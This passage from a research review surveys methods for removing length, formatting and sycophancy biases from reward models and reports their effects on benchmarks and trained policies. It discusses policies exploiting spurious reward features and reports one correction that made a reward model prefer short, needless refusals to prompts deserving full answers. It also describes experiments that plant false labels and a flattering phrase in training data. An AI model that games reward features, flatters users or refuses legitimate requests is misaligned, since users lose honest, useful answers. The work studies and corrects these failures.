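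The researchers also used the features they had found in the Skywork model to correct other reward models. For one of these, Tulu, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. The correction had reversed Tulu's style bias and damaged its judgement of content.

Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse features are necessary, because a simpler method, which subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at several layers, lowered overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. Their conclusion is probably too strong, since the combined correction of Fein and colleagues also used average differences, though only at the final layer, and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

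Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, corrected for style by reweighting the training data. They first estimated how giving more weight to each training comparison would affect the reward model's performance on RM-Bench. To do this, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model and calculated

$$\chi_j(\phi)=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_j-L\big],$$

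where $\phi$ is the loss on one part of the benchmark, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training comparison $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. Suppose that the altered models that do unusually well on comparison $j$ also tend to do well on the Hard part of the benchmark. The covariance is then positive and $\chi_j$ is negative, so giving the comparison more weight should lower the Hard loss.

Wang and colleagues then solved for the smallest change to the comparisons' weights that would raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and trained a new reward model with the resulting weights. About 5% of the 74,508 comparisons received a negative weight, and the researchers swapped the winner and loser in these.

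Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, averaged over five training runs. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench barely changed, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. But the averages hid serious damage on prompts that look unsafe but deserve a full answer:

| Comparisons | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96.3% | 52.2% |
| Normal | 92.2% | 75.4% |
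| Hard | 74.9% | 89.1% |

The correct answer to these prompts is usually a full response, and the incorrect one is a short refusal. The reweighted model had become much more likely to prefer the refusal. It lost 16.8 points on Normal comparisons, where the styles match, so the correction did more than remove an unfair advantage. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to 2,112 training comparisons whose losing answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment. Such comparisons teach a reward model to penalise needless refusals, but they also seem to teach it to prefer longer answers.

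A more detailed target, with separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt, raised Hard accuracy on RM-Bench by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7, but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points. RewardBench 2 is the more independent test because the correction used RM-Bench losses as its target.

Although RM-Bench varies both length and formatting, the reweighting acted mainly on length. Comparisons where the preferred answer was much longer tended to get lower weights, while formatting was almost unrelated to the weights when the two answers were similar in length. A single target for several biases may therefore mostly correct one of them.

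### What happened to trained policies

Two of these research groups trained policies. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, attach a small classifier to the reward model during training. The classifier tries to tell from the model's representations of two answers which one has the feature, for example which is longer. The training favours reward models that predict the human choice well but give the classifier little to work with. In formal terms, it aims to maximise

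$$I(P;\,x,y_1,y_2)-\lambda\, I(P;\,b),$$

where $P$ is the predicted preference, $b$ records which answer has the feature, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Unlike an ordinary correlation, mutual information also detects relationships that don't follow a straight line.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* uses invariance training with a similar aim but requires the distributions of scores to match. Li and colleagues object that this could push answers of different quality towards the same score. Their own method has a milder version of this risk, because if longer answers in the training data are often better, a representation that hides which answer is longer may also lose some information about quality.

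In their main experiments, Li and colleagues treated each bias separately. For formatting, they planted false labels in favour of bold text and lists. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text to the same text without it 89.0% of the time, and lists 92.5% of the time. Their method reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. Accuracy rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points on three parts of RewardBench and fell by 5.3 points on the fourth. For sycophancy, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly in preferred answers. With the heaviest contamination, their method was 86.2% accurate on comparisons where the wrong answer contained the phrase, compared with 79.7% for ordinary training.

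The correlation between length and score fell only from 0.53 to 0.47, but policies trained on the corrected scores still did well. The one trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average accuracy of 66.2% on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, compared with 62.8% for the baseline and 63.3% for a policy trained with an open Skywork reward model. Its answers were also shorter than the baseline's, at 679 tokens instead of 754.

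A flat length penalty in the same experiment lowered average accuracy to 61.4%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell to 8 points below the baseline. Lamparth and colleagues also found that a length penalty made answers both shorter and less accurate. Li and colleagues shortened answers without losing accuracy, which suggests that the crude method caused the harm, rather than the shorter length. However, the nine tests would not detect a policy that had become more flattering or overconfident.

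Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, corrected for five features together: length, the number of paragraphs, word overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. They looked for neurons whose activation rose or fell with each feature across 500 benchmark examples. When the reward model scored a new answer, they replaced those neurons' activations with their median values, so the neurons could no longer carry information about the answer.

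The number of neurons to replace for each of the five features could take seven values, which gives $7^5=16{,}807$ combinations. An automatic search tried 100 of them and chose the one with the highest accuracy on the same 500 examples. The combination chosen for GRM, which has 2 billion parameters, replaced about 21,500 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. The combination chosen for the larger FsfairX replaced only 1,900, or less than 0.1%. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by less than 0.2 points for both models.

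Shinoda and colleagues then had the reward models label answers to about 60,000 prompts and trained language models on the labels with direct preference optimization. The table shows the average number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers in Gemma 2 9B's answers after training on GRM's labels. The "fitted length curve" is Huang and colleagues' correction, described earlier.

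| Training | Characters | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,323 | 7.80 | 0.42 | 14.8 |
| Uncorrected GRM | 1,538 | 8.62 | 0.50 | 21.2 |
| Flat length penalty | 1,194 | 7.64 | 0.66 | 18.3 |
| Fitted length curve | 1,446 | 8.40 | 0.62 | 20.0 |
| Five features corrected | 1,511 | 7.85 | 0.49 | 20.1 |

Both length-only corrections increased exclamation marks with GRM, as the theory of bias substitution would predict. They also reduced bold text and paragraph breaks, presumably because shorter answers contain fewer of both. The increase in exclamation marks was small, came from only 80 MT-Bench questions, and did not appear when FsfairX supplied the labels. Still, this is one of the few direct measurements of how correcting one feature changes others in a policy's answers.

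The joint correction avoided the increase in exclamation marks, but it had much less effect on the main target. It shortened answers by only 2%, and the policy still used far more bold text than before training. With FsfairX, the joint correction changed almost nothing, and average length went from 1,612 to 1,611 characters.

The policies still seemed to improve. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate rose in all four combinations of reward model and language model, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and the ordinary win rate rose in three. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose by up to a point in three of the four. But the Gemma policy trained with FsfairX gained about two points on both win rates even though its answers were almost as long and as heavily formatted as before. That gain must have another cause, which could be chance.

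In all four combinations, the flat length penalty raised the length-adjusted win rate more than the joint correction did, but it lowered the ordinary win rate. Which method looks better therefore depends on how much the evaluation rewards longer answers. Shinoda and colleagues also tested whether all five features were needed by leaving out one at a time. The full correction gave the best ordinary win rate, but leaving out overlap slightly improved the length-adjusted win rate, and leaving out length improved the MT-Bench score.

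### What the studies measured

The table lists what each group corrected and what it checked afterwards. "Other features" means spurious features or unwanted behaviours that the correction didn't target.

| Study | Features treated | Together or separately | Effect on targets | Effect on accuracy | Other features measured | Policy trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Length, position, uncertainty, confidence | Together | Mostly reduced when treated separately; not measured for the combination | RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3% | None | No; best-of-64 for length only |
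| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Length, jargon, vagueness | Together; structure and sycophancy only separately | Disagreement with people down 4 to 18 points | RewardBench down about 0.9% | None after joint training | No |
| Shinoda and colleagues | Length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks, bold text | Together | Slightly reduced with one reward model, almost unchanged with the other | RewardBench up less than 0.2 points | Four formatting features, for length-only corrections | Yes |
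| Sun and colleagues | Markdown, politeness | Separately | Hard accuracy up 7.3 points for Markdown | RM-Bench up less than 1 point | None | No |
| Li and colleagues | Length, a flattering phrase, bold text and lists | Separately in the main experiments | Formatting bias nearly gone, length correlation slightly lower | Mostly higher | None in the length experiment | Yes, for length |
| Wang and colleagues | Length and formatting | Through one target, which mainly affected length | Hard accuracy up 14.2 points | RewardBench 2 down 1.4 points | Preference for needless refusals, which rose sharply | No |

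Jointly correcting three to five simple features reduced accuracy only slightly on fixed tests. But the last two columns show that researchers have hardly tested whether a policy would exploit some other feature. Wang and colleagues found serious harm outside their target because their benchmark happened to include prompts that revealed it, but they didn't train a policy to see whether it would refuse more often. Shinoda and colleagues measured several features in trained policies, but only formatting features that their joint correction already covered. The same testing gap exists for CaLLM, the joint correction for language-model judges.

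We therefore can't tell from these studies how common bias substitution is after a joint correction. Groups that have already trained policies could easily measure this by testing those policies for overconfidence, flattery and needless refusals, without training anything new.
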